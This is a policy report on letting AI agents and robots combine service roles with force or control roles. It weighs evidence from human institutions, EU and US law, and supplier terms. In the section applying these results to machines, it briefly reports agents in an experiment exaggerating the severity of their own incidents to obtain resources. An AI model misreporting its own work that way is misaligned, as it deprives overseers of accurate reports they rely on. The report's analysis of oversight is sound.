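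The gap between nurses and doctors widens in harder cases, and this pattern should broadly apply to AI agents too. This suggests limiting an agent by the difficulty of the situation as well as by its job title. A robot might be fit to turn people away from a locked staff entrance but not to judge a dispute between a couple in the lobby. The size of the gap will not carry over, because it reflects how particular nurses and doctors trained.

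Testing could work better for AI agents than for people. Members of the same profession differ so much that an employer learns little about an individual nurse or doctor from a licence. Copies of one agent, running the same version with the same tools and instructions, should differ far less, so an employer can learn more about the rest by testing one. That advantage disappears if deployers change the set-up, which is another reason for a credential to lapse when they do.

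Leng's warning about supervision applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Suppose a robot concierge flags intruders for two years and a human guard confirms each alarm before anyone acts. A spotless record would show that the robot and the guard work well together, but not that the robot could do the job alone, especially if nobody had recorded how often the guard overruled it. An owner would need records of those decisions before removing the guard to save money, and the NHS did not have equivalent records for its associates.

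## What happens when people hold a service role and a force or control role at once?

The evidence from people is strongest against letting them check their own work, as a trader at Barings Bank did before he bankrupted it. The evidence on combining service with force is more mixed. Police officers stationed in schools may reduce fights, but they also get many more students suspended. Cities that sent health workers instead of police to some emergency calls had fewer arrests and no visible rise in serious crime. Hardly any of this research makes the comparison the hotel's owner needs, between one person doing both jobs and two people doing one each.

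### Police officers in schools

About half of US public schools had a school resource officer on site at least once a week in 2017–18. School resource officers are police officers with the power to arrest, and many also mentor students or teach classes about the law. A student may therefore confide in someone who can later arrest them.

Schools with officers differ from schools without them in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. In *The Thin Blue Line in Schools*, Sorensen, Avila-Acosta and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using federal grant decisions. The US Justice Department scored police forces' applications for money to put officers in schools, and funded those above a cut-off. A force that just cleared the cut-off should closely resemble one that just missed it, so later differences between their schools are probably due to the officers. The main comparison covered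 about 3,000 schools. Because many schools shared an officer, clearing the cut-off gave the average school an extra quarter of an officer, and the researchers scaled up the results to estimate the effect of one full-time officer.

| Outcome | Change per 100 students | Change from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Violence without guns | 0.5–0.6 fewer incidents | About 30% lower |
| Reported gun offences | 0.04–0.06 more | Over 150% higher |
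| Out-of-school suspensions | 1.4–3.0 more students | 35–80% higher |
| Expulsions | 0.04–0.15 more students | 25–90% higher |
| Arrests and referrals to police | 0.04–0.21 more students | 10–50% higher |

In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean five or six fewer attacks and threats, and 14 to 30 more suspended students. The school would suspend two to six extra students for each violent incident that an officer prevented.

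The fall in violence is less certain than the rise in suspensions, which held up in the researchers' checks. The fall appeared only after they adjusted for differences between schools and police forces, and it disappeared or reversed when they used another standard way of handling the counts. Reported gun offences probably rose because officers found more guns. Shootings are too rare for the study to show whether officers prevent them.

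The extra punishment also fell unevenly. An officer led to 5.2 more suspensions per 100 Black students, nearly double the increase for white students, and 5.8 more per 100 students with disabilities. Some of the estimated gaps between groups are imprecise.

Officers in schools cannot suspend students, because that decision belongs to the school. Sorensen and colleagues think officers notice and report more misbehaviour, and they point out that an officer can also press a principal to act by threatening an arrest. Professional guidance tells officers to stay out of routine discipline, but this boundary didn't hold in many schools, and some officers regularly take part. In a survey the researchers cite, officers in schools with more Black students were more involved in discipline, while those in schools with more white students focused on outside threats. A hotel that tells its concierge to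 use force only against intruders would be relying on a similar written boundary between two roles.

Other studies agree more that police in schools increase punishment than that they improve safety. *Making Schools Safer and/or Escalating Disciplinary Response*, by Sorensen, Shen and Bushway, also found a drop in serious violence alongside more suspensions and police referrals in North Carolina's middle schools. But a national review led by Benjamin Fisher found that police in schools did not reduce crime or violence, according to Undark's *Are Schools With Armed Police Actually Safer* (2024). The harm to students may also last. When Texas districts received federal money for school police, their middle-school students later became 2.5% less likely to finish high school, according to a 2019 study by Weisburst. Many districts that removed officers in 2020 have still brought them back, Sorensen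 and Avila-Acosta (2023) report in *Navigating the tradeoffs of police in schools*.

All of these studies compare schools that have more police with schools that have fewer, and none compares officers who mentor students with officers who only guard the gate. An officer who only guards the gate might cause just as many suspensions, or more, because they wouldn't know the students. The results are therefore decent evidence against bringing arrest powers into a place built for another purpose, but little evidence on whether adding mentoring to an officer's job makes things worse.

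### One person with both jobs

A teacher who carries a gun is a purer case of stacking, since one person holds both roles all day, but there is almost no evidence about it. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, reports that RAND's review of studies of US gun laws found none on armed school staff that met its standard. In RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), project leader Andrew Morral said that a surprisingly large number of gun policies still had no studies or only inconclusive ones.

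Campaigners sometimes present this lack of evidence as a finding. Everytown, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, states in *Unpacking Arming Teachers Laws* (2025) that there is no evidence that arming teachers deters shootings or makes them less deadly. That is a fair reason to doubt confident claims in favour of the policy, but there is also no good evidence that it fails to deter shootings.

Probation and parole officers are better studied, and research on them offers the best support for combining the two roles. They help people find work and treatment, and they can also send them back to prison. In 2005 Paparozzi and Gendreau found that high-risk parolees did better under officers who balanced help with enforcement than under officers who leaned heavily towards either. The officers were not assigned at random, so their approach may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding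 is evidence against the view that care and control always undermine each other. A parolee also knows from the first meeting that the officer holds both powers, whereas a hotel guest may not learn that an AI concierge does until it stops them from leaving.

### Taking work away from the police

The opposite experiment is to take service work away from people who carry guns. The law professor Barry Friedman supplied much of the theory for it. In *Disaggregating the Police Function*, Friedman (2021) blames shootings and needless arrests on the way cities assign work. Police spend much of their time on social problems for which they have barely any training, so he finds the harm unsurprising. Reformers usually treat these harms as side effects of policing and try to limit them with lawsuits and prosecutions. Friedman wants either a very different police workforce, or other agencies to handle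 social problems with the police in the background. He also proposes replacing much of policing with a new corps of generalist first responders.

This argument mixes the fitness objection, that officers are poorly trained, with the combination objection, that they use force and arrest too often because both are always available to them. Better training should fix the first problem but not the second. Friedman himself proposes generalists, so his concern is that force comes with every job, not that one person does many jobs.

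Denver tried something close to this in June 2020. Its Support Team Assistance Response (STAR) programme sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic in a van to some emergency calls, such as those about trespassing, drunkenness or a person's welfare. Police still handled calls involving weapons, threats or violence. The six-month pilot ran in eight of the city's 36 police precincts, on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m.

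*A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) compared changes in crime reports in the eight precincts STAR served with changes in Denver's other precincts. Reports of the minor offences that STAR might affect fell by 34%, while more serious crime showed no detectable change. Denver's police were already trained to handle mental health crises, so the result suggests that a separate team improved on what training had achieved.

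Some of the fall certainly came from a change in recording, because STAR's staff could not record offences. Dee and Pyne tried to estimate how much. The 34% fall amounts to about 1,376 offences. The team answered 748 calls, and such calls had previously produced an average of 1.4 recorded offences each, so unrecorded offences could explain about 1,047 of the fall. Dee and Pyne took the remaining 329 or so as a sign that actual crime had fallen too. But the margin of error on the 34% runs from roughly 24% to 42%, or about 970 to 1,700 offences, so the remainder could be due to chance.

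Dee and Pyne also found that minor offences fell at times when the van was not running, which missing paperwork on STAR calls cannot explain. *Alternative Crisis Response*, published by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds research on policing, suggests that a surge in serious crime may have drawn police away from minor offences in the pilot area. That could reduce recorded offences at all hours. Serious crime did not rise faster in the pilot area than in other precincts, which weakens this explanation, but police chiefs could still have moved officers out of the pilot area. The evidence that STAR reduced contact with the criminal justice system is therefore much better than the evidence that it reduced crime.

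### Durham and Eugene

Unarmed 911 response teams have spread from six US programmes in 2020 to nearly 100 cities, according to NPR's *How unarmed 911 teams are reshaping public safety in nearly 100 cities* (2026). The programme in Durham, North Carolina, comes closer to testing the effects of combining service and force roles, because it runs several kinds of response side by side. A clinician may handle a call by phone, an unarmed team may go in person, or a clinician may go with a police officer.

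In *What is the Best Response?*, Ba, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied emergency calls there from 2021 to 2024. They compared calls that qualified for the programme with similar calls that didn't, before and after it began. When the programme's teams responded, the share of calls that led to a crime report fell by 9.2 percentage points, a drop of more than half, and the share that led to an arrest fell by 2.8 points from about 5%. They found no sign that situations escalated more often. The teams asked for backup more often at first, but less often as the programme matured.

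Nearly all the improvement came from the responses without police. Pairs of a clinician and an officer got results much like those of ordinary police. This looks like good evidence that expertise does not help much when someone with the power to arrest is present, though the pairs went to riskier calls, where an arrest may have been harder to avoid.

Eugene, Oregon, has the oldest programme of this kind. In *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing*, Davis, Norris and colleagues (2026) studied the programme's expansion to new hours and a neighbouring city after 2014. On calls that got a team because of the expansion, the chance of an arrest fell by 24 percentage points, from about 32%. Most of that drop came from police detaining fewer people they judged a danger to themselves or others. The team went alone in about 40% of these responses. In most of the others, police arrived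 first, checked for danger, called in the team and then left.

Most of the fall in arrests came from the shared calls, which seems to contradict the Durham result. The most likely explanation is that Eugene's officers handed the calls over and left, while Durham's stayed in the pair. If so, the useful design is a guard who can come quickly and then leave. A hotel would need two robots to copy this.

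Separating the roles also has limits. Even after the expansion, Eugene's teams attended only 8% of emergency calls. When a team happened to be free for one more call, the effect on arrests was small and statistically insignificant, and about half of those calls would otherwise have received no response. *Shrinking the Police Footprint* argues that plans to divert work from police are old and struggle because of the nature of police work. In Eugene, for example, a dispatcher often cannot tell over the phone whether a scene is safe. A hotel that splits the roles between robots will likewise need someone to decide which robot to send, based on poor information.

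Part of the benefit may come from how the public reacts. NPR followed Rob Crisp, a member of Durham's team, as he persuaded a man to leave private land. Crisp summed up his message as "I don't have a gun. I don't have a badge." If people knew that a concierge could restrain them, it could not reassure them in that way, even if it spoke gently.

### The stewards at Manchester Arena

In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. The security contractor was Showsec, which had unlicensed staff checking bags. Its unlicensed stewards worked alongside licensed guards and could lawfully help with crowds and watch doors as part of running an event.

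About 15 minutes before the explosion, a member of the public told a 19-year-old steward, Mohammed Agha, about a suspicious man with a large rucksack. Agha had no security licence or radio, and he believed he could not leave the door he was there to watch. He waited about eight minutes until he could tell a colleague, Kyle Lawler. Lawler had a licence and a radio, but he said he could not get through to the control room, and nobody there got the message. He also said he had worried that people would call him racist if he was wrong.

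Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, found in 2021 that this was one of several missed opportunities. He held the British Transport Police, Showsec and the arena's operator mainly responsible for them. He recommended a review of the gaps in guard licensing and a legal duty on venues to protect the public from attacks. Parliament made that duty law in 2025.

The man with a licence did no better than Agha, so the missing licence doesn't seem to explain the failure. Agha's conflicting duties are more instructive. Watching his door and acting on a warning were both reasonable until they required him to be in two places. His employer had given him part of a security role without the means to carry it out. A robot would have a built-in radio but still only one body, so a robot concierge carrying someone's bags would face the same choice. This is one case, chosen because it ended in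 disaster, so it can't show how often such duties conflict.

### Auditors who sell advice

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, valuations, and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it.

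Good evidence that the ban improved audits is hard to find. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of manipulating their earnings, but other researchers disputed how they had measured this. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from such services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no clear link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditor for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress banned. Corrections were less common where the auditor also gave tax advice.

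These studies mostly use data from before the ban. The ban may well have helped, but nobody can cleanly isolate its effect by comparing audits from before and after it. The same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on companies' internal controls, and Andersen's collapse frightened the whole profession.

The tax result suggests that a ban might sacrifice useful knowledge. An auditor who also handles a company's taxes may understand its accounts better, just as the concierge who checked in the man from room 412 knows more about him than a guard who has never met him.

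Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) also found bias when they asked professional auditors to judge the accounting in several invented cases. The auditors were about 30% more likely to approve it if they imagined working for the company than for an outsider doing business with it. The experiment involved no consulting, so a ban on consulting would leave this bias in place, and separating two roles does little to reduce it if the same client still pays for the one that remains.

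### The trader who settled his own trades

Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British bank. The back office confirmed, recorded and paid for the trades. From 1992 he hid losses in an error account. They came to about £2 million at the end of that year, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. When Barings failed in February 1995, they had reached £827 million, more than the bank could cover.

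In the summer of 1994, Barings' internal auditors reported that Leeson could override the controls because he managed both sides of the business, and they recommended dividing the work. The bank did not act in time. About three-quarters of the final loss came in 1995, so separating the roles promptly could have prevented most of it.

An ordinary clerk who settled the trades would have seen the losses without special skill, and Leeson could hide them for so long because he was that clerk's boss. Separating trading from settlement would not have guaranteed that the fraud was caught, though. Barings' managers in London kept sending Leeson large sums without establishing what they were for, and a separate back office run by similarly trusting people might have missed the fraud too.

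### Which results would apply to machines

Combining a service role with a force or control role can cause harm through the worker's psychology, the reactions of the people they deal with, or the structure of the job. Replacing the worker with an AI agent changes the first most.

| Combination | What the evidence supports | Where the cause mostly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and settling | Strong case against | Structure; fear and ambition supplied the motive |
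| Auditing and consulting | Weak case against | The worker's psychology and the source of the fee |
| Policing and mentoring in schools | Moderate case against adding police; the mix itself is untested | Structure, plus the officer's and the school's judgement |
| Armed police and crisis care | Fairly strong case against, for low-risk calls | The public's reactions and the powers at hand |
| Stewarding and security | Suggestive, from one disaster | Structure, plus one guard's fear of being wrong |
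| Teaching and carrying a gun | Open | Unknown |
| Supervising and helping parolees | Some evidence in favour | The officer's skill and the parolee's trust |

An agent rewarded for good results has a reason to hide bad ones, even though it would not fear losing its job as Leeson did. Agents in Kanchi's experiment exaggerated the severity of their own incidents when this got them resources. The rule against checking one's own work therefore applies to agents almost unchanged. In the hotel, it would apply equally to a robot that worked only as a guard.

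The results on service and force apply less directly to machines. A machine that watches everyone will notice more misbehaviour than a school officer does, and if the hotel acts on all of it, punishment could increase by more than it does with school officers. Guests may also stay wary of a robot that can grab them, however it works inside. But a machine need not take offence or panic when someone shouts at it, and those human reactions probably account for some of the arrests that unarmed teams avoid, though none of the studies measures how many.

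A laboratory could run the missing comparison with AI agents. It could simulate thousands of nights in a hotel lobby with the same model, and count the wrongful restraints and missed intruders. In half of the simulations, one agent would hold both roles, and in the rest, two agents would hold one each. The laboratory would still need real guests to find out what they stop telling a concierge that can detain them.

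## What do current laws and supplier terms already forbid?

No major rule in Europe or the United States bars a service robot from also being used as a guard. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it puts new duties on anyone who gives an AI system a purpose on its high-risk list. But that list covers recognising faces at a distance, not physically restraining people, and the duties don't start until December 2027. American proposals mostly concern weapons. Some suppliers set stricter limits, but they can change their terms, and a deployer may be able to ignore them once it has the robot.

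### Changing the purpose under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider declares in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if that purpose is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

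Deployers normally have lighter duties than providers. But under the amended law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems, so it fits role stacking well. A hotel that bought a robot to carry bags and then gave it a high-risk security task would apparently become a provider, even if it changed only the robot's instructions.

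The company that sold the robot would no longer be the provider of that system. It would still have to give the hotel technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. However, it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hotel that ignored such a warning would have to show that the robot met the Act's requirements without the company's records. Few hotels could do that, so a clear warning could work almost like a ban for deployers who obey the law.

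Small print alone doesn't give the maker this protection. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a maker that presents a system as useful for nearly everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses too. It then has the provider's duties from the start. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. For example, a company whose video showed its robot picking known thieves out of a crowd could hardly rely on a clause forbidding that use. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

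The rule is less clear when an owner adds small tasks one at a time, because the owner may never notice a change of purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In the meantime, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, advises operators to work out in advance which changes would bring new duties.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act does not define an agent, so an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. The paper therefore recommends that providers keep a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A hotel that updated such an inventory with every new task would at least notice when its concierge agent had taken on a guard's work. The paper also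 concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

If the maker sold the robot for the high-risk task in the first place, the hotel remains a deployer. Its duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are still substantial:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight.
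- It must monitor the robot, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.
- If it has reason to think the robot is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend the robot and alert the supplier and the authorities.
- It must tell its workers about the system, and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

The last duty partly addresses the concern about guests who never agreed to be policed, because they would at least learn that the robot was judging them.

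### What the high-risk list covers

Annex III covers only the uses it names in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The next table applies examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* and *Law Enforcement* pages to the hotel. None of the examples involves a concierge, so the classifications are inferences.

| What the robot does | Likely status under Annex III | Closest example or reason |
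|---|---|---|
| Greets guests and carries bags | Not high-risk | Ordinary service work is not on the list |
| Reports that someone is in a closed corridor | Not high-risk | Thermal cameras that detect trespassers on railway tracks |
| Matches faces across the lobby against a list of suspected thieves | High-risk | Identifying a suspected burglar from CCTV on private property |
| Checks the faces of people who step up to the door against a list of banned guests | Not high-risk | Checking for banned fans at a stadium entrance |
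| Calls a guard when guests' faces and voices seem aggressive | High-risk | Screening the mood of a concert crowd |
| Blocks a door or restrains someone, without using biometrics | Probably not high-risk | Force by private guards is not on the list |

The list of high-risk uses is lopsided because it mainly concerns judgements about people based on their data. It covers a robot that recognises a suspected thief from across the room and tells the manager, but probably not one that pins down anybody who steps over a rope. Its law enforcement entries apply only to public authorities and to private firms doing outsourced public work, so they don't cover a hotel guarding its own lobby.

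Product law may fill part of this gap, because a robot is also a machine. An assessment of the machine could cover how hard it grips, but would be less suited to deciding whether the robot should detain anyone. Ordinary laws against assault and unlawful detention also apply to the hotel, though they mostly take effect after someone has been hurt.

The European Commission's draft chapter on Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a robot that matches faces is high-risk even if a guard confirms every match. (The exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks don't cover systems that profile people.) The same draft counts linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. If a concierge robot collected faces and a separate guard robot matched them, the pair would be high-risk. The Act therefore doesn't reduce a hotel's duties for separating the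 two roles or add any for combining them.

Many police robot tasks also fall outside the high-risk list. Its law enforcement entries cover assessing who may become a victim, lie detection, judging evidence, predicting reoffending, and profiling people during investigations. The Commission's examples of tasks outside those entries include detecting weapons, noticing a fighting stance, and sending a robot or drone to look for armed people at a crime scene. Systems that catch drivers breaking road safety rules are also outside them. If the Hangzhou robots worked in Europe, spotting violations might therefore not be high-risk, but directing traffic might be, since the critical infrastructure entries include road traffic.

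The Act bans some functions outright, whichever system performs them, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Those bans have applied since February 2025, but lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A hotel that gives its AI concierge face-matching duties today has about a year before any of the high-risk rules apply. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it's unclear whether a new line of instruction would count as a design change.

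### American rules on armed robots

American proposals start from the weapon, not from a change of purpose. They also differ in whom they would bind.

| Rule or proposal | Police | Civilians | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy | Yes | No | No deadly force by robot | Adopted in 2022 |
| New York City bill | Yes | No | No armed robots, and no use likely to kill | Proposed in March 2021 |
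| Massachusetts bill | Yes, except bomb squads | Yes, except defence contractors | No weaponised robots | Still a bill in April 2024 |
| New York State bill | No | Yes | No weaponising of robots | Proposed |
| Montana bill | Yes | Yes | No weaponised robots | Proposed |

San Francisco's supervisors reversed their approval of police robots armed with explosives after what Gizmodo called a fierce public backlash. Before the first vote, EFF had warned of mission creep, a form of piecemeal addition in which police acquire equipment for extreme cases and end up using it in everyday ones. The city forbade the final function, deadly force, but left police free to add others.

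The New York City bill, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model for other cities, had a broader test. It would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to kill. The second ban matters for reassignment because a rule about how officers use a robot would more surely cover a case like the one in Dallas than a rule about how the manufacturer built it.

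New York's state bill is aimed at civilians. In Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, called the bill an important step but said police use of robots needed limits too. Montana's bill would apply to everyone, including local police.

The Massachusetts bill would regulate how police use robots as well as ban weapons. Supporters describe robots as useful in energy, construction and public safety, and want "basic guardrails" against misuse, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Responsible Robotics Act* (2024). Except in an emergency, police would need a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, the ACLU explains. This rule would apply even if the robot is unarmed and touches nobody. Information about police use of robots would also be a public record, according to the ACLU.

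None of these bills seems to have become a general law on police robots. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), an EFF post from 30 November, describes lawmakers and residents across the country as realising that no laws protect them from police using armed drones and robots. That is a campaigner's summary, but a campaigner on this subject would probably have known about a statewide ban in Massachusetts or Montana.

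In October, Atlanta's council was debating a new proposal, the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, which council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced because of concern about AI in policing and the military. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) includes the remark that "it doesn't take a lot to weaponize what is already there". This is a worry about stacking, since it concerns machines that people already own for other reasons.

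In June, EFF's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) had set out what such laws should do. They should cover drones as well as robots, forbid any bodily harm, including by pepper spray, tasers, rubber bullets or ramming, and stop cities from buying weaponised machines at all. EFF also wants to restrict "multi-purpose drones and robots" from causing harm. This last demand comes nearest to a rule on stacking, because it depends on the machine having other jobs. But it adds little, since EFF would forbid police robots from harming anyone in any case.

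The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, proposes in *Accountability* that regulation should list precisely which uses of robots are authorised, and that regulators, not individual agencies, should decide what is on the list. A police department could not then add a function just because the robot was capable of it. It would have to seek approval first, even for an unarmed use.

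The Policing Project's proposal has an advantage over a weapons ban because police robots do many kinds of work. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) groups this work into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing, and a weapons ban deals only with use of force. But the proposal covers police, who already answer to elected governments, whereas no equivalent body approves the duties of a private hotel's robot.

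The hotel example also shows the limits of rules about weapons. An owner who fitted the concierge with a taser would probably break the New York State bill if it became law. But a ban limited to mounted weapons wouldn't stop the owner from telling it to hold people by the arms, even though a strong enough machine can kill someone by restraining them badly. Outside policing, governments at a UN conference agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but didn't decide whether the rules would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

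### What robot makers have promised

In a 2022 letter reproduced by Axios, six robot makers also pledged not to weaponise their robots or the robots' software, or to support others in weaponising the robots. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. It is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it leaves companies free to sell unarmed robots for surveillance, scouting or guarding.

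The signatories' later conduct mostly fits that wording. Boston Dynamics forbids customers from arming its robots and has threatened to revoke the licence of any that do, according to the ACLU of Florida. It has kept selling to police. New York's mayor at the time, Eric Adams, welcomed four of its Spot robots back in 2023, and the immigration agency's planned purchase would go further. The pledge allows all of this as long as the robots stay unarmed.

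Unitree's bodyguard robot is a harder case. The robot in the video carries no weapon, so Unitree can argue that it has kept its pledge. But the companies that made the pledge said they feared losing public trust, and a humanoid that knocks someone to the ground would probably damage that trust even if it was unarmed. The pledge therefore bars combining everyday work with an armed role, but it permits combining that work with an unarmed bodyguard role, which raises some of the same fears.

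A pledge also binds only those who sign it. Ghost Robotics, which was not one of the six signatories, built a robot dog with a rifle and marketed it to the military. A buyer who wants an armed robot can go to that company, so the signatories lose the sale without preventing the use. Public pressure has sometimes worked better. The police supplier Axon paused its plan for taser drones in schools after a national backlash, but Campus Guardian Angel entered the same market a few years later.

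A company's limits can change quickly. Many people believed that the American drone maker Skydio would not let the military put weapons on its drones. When a podcast host asked about this in June 2026, chief executive Adam Bry said that the company had got some things wrong and that its earlier statements had created this impression. In the passage quoted by EFF, he said it was easy for people in a Silicon Valley office to assume they understood the technology, decide that a use seemed evil and ban it, an approach he called "ultimately misguided".

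Bry has a reasonable point that a drone maker may know little about the situations soldiers face, and its staff have no democratic authority to decide what an army may do. His argument is weaker as a reason to set no limits at all, because the maker probably knows better than anyone how the drone fails. He was talking about the military. EFF fears that the same attitude will extend to the police, who buy fleets of Skydio drones to send to emergency calls, but Bry didn't announce any change for police customers.

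### Anthropic and the US defence department

AI companies also limit what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned using its services for weapons and automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as law enforcement and medicine. A review requirement like this would let a clinic or a police force add a high-consequence function to an agent if a human reviewed the decisions, so it regulates the agent's autonomy more than the combination of its roles.

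The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test of such limits. Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for every lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and a contract worth $200 million collapsed. In a sense, the dispute was about combining roles, because the military already used a general-purpose model for other work and the question was whether the supplier could rule out two further functions in advance.

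*Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's limits created unacceptable operational uncertainty. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and can't stop during an operation to discuss with a company whether its terms allow a target. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's board. On the other side, terms that allow "every lawful use" protect people only as well as the law does, and there is little law on autonomous weapons. A supplier that doubts its model's judgement also has good reason not to sell it for killing people, just as a hospital shouldn't let a surgeon it doubts operate.

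The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts, and Anthropic sued in March 2026. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was "illegal and baseless" and violated the company's constitutional rights. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

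Less than a month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result and upheld the exclusion from military contracts, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, although one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its options. Lin's court is in California, outside the appeals court's territory, so this was not an ordinary reversal of her ruling. In practice, the September decision leaves the Pentagon in the stronger position.

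A company may still refuse to sell an agent for certain functions, and even Lin's ruling left the customer free to use another supplier. But few suppliers will risk refusing if a powerful customer can also cut them off from other business. A hotel chain has no such power over its robot supplier, so the case is more relevant to governments than to ordinary deployers.

### How far a contract binds the deployer

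The dispute is also indirect evidence that suppliers' terms can constrain buyers. The Pentagon would have had less reason to fight over Anthropic's limits if it could have ignored them. How tightly such terms constrain a buyer depends mainly on what the supplier still controls after the sale.

A supplier has the most control when it runs the model on its own computers. It can look for signs of forbidden use and cut off the customer's access, which would disable the agent at once. But it sees only what passes through its systems. A request to match a man's face to a photograph might come from a hotel bar checking ages or from a guard deciding whom to throw out, and the deployer has no reason to explain which.

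Suppliers have less control over a robot that the customer has bought. Boston Dynamics can revoke a software licence, but the threat matters only if the company finds out about the misuse and the robot still depends on it for things such as updates, repairs or permission to start. If the robot works without a connection, the owner may keep using it for years. Control is weakest over a model that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Its licence may forbid guard work, but the company that released it often won't know who is using it or for what.

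A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If the hotel sells its robot, the new owner may never have accepted the maker's terms, though a software licence might still apply. A guest whom the robot injures usually can't sue the hotel for breaking its promise to the supplier, because the guest isn't a party to the contract. The supplier could sue, but it may have little to gain from suing a paying customer.

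The terms can still help the guest in a claim against the hotel. If the maker had warned against using the concierge to restrain people and the hotel did so anyway, the hotel would struggle to claim that it took reasonable care. The warning would be evidence that the hotel knew of the danger, which matters under the rules on negligent entrustment. Written limits may therefore make deployers more careful even if suppliers never enforce them.

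European law goes further by letting regulators enforce some supplier terms. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that ignores the provider's instructions for a high-risk system will break the law as well as the contract, and a regulator can act even if the supplier would rather keep the customer. If the provider has clearly excluded a use, whoever overrides that exclusion also takes on the provider's duties. But these rules cover only uses on the high-risk list. If the hotel owner tells the robot concierge to hold intruders until the police arrive, the maker's terms may be the only rules written specifically for the robot, and the maker decides whether to write them, check compliance or change them later.

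## How is medicine beginning to license AI by role?

Medicine is the first field in which a government has written rules for one AI system in one role. Since early 2026, Utah has let a company's AI renew certain prescriptions while doctors check its decisions, and researchers have proposed similar national licences. These schemes limit each role separately, so an agent that holds one clinical role can gain another if it qualifies. Evidence is limited because Utah's first pilot was still in its first phase in November.

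### Two proposals for a national licence

US regulators usually treat medical AI as a device. This works for a product from one manufacturer that does one narrow job, such as classifying spots on a lung scan. It works less well for a general-purpose system, because one company may build the model, another may adapt it and a third may add plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly responsible for the result. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and colleagues therefore propose licensing generative AI much as states license clinicians.

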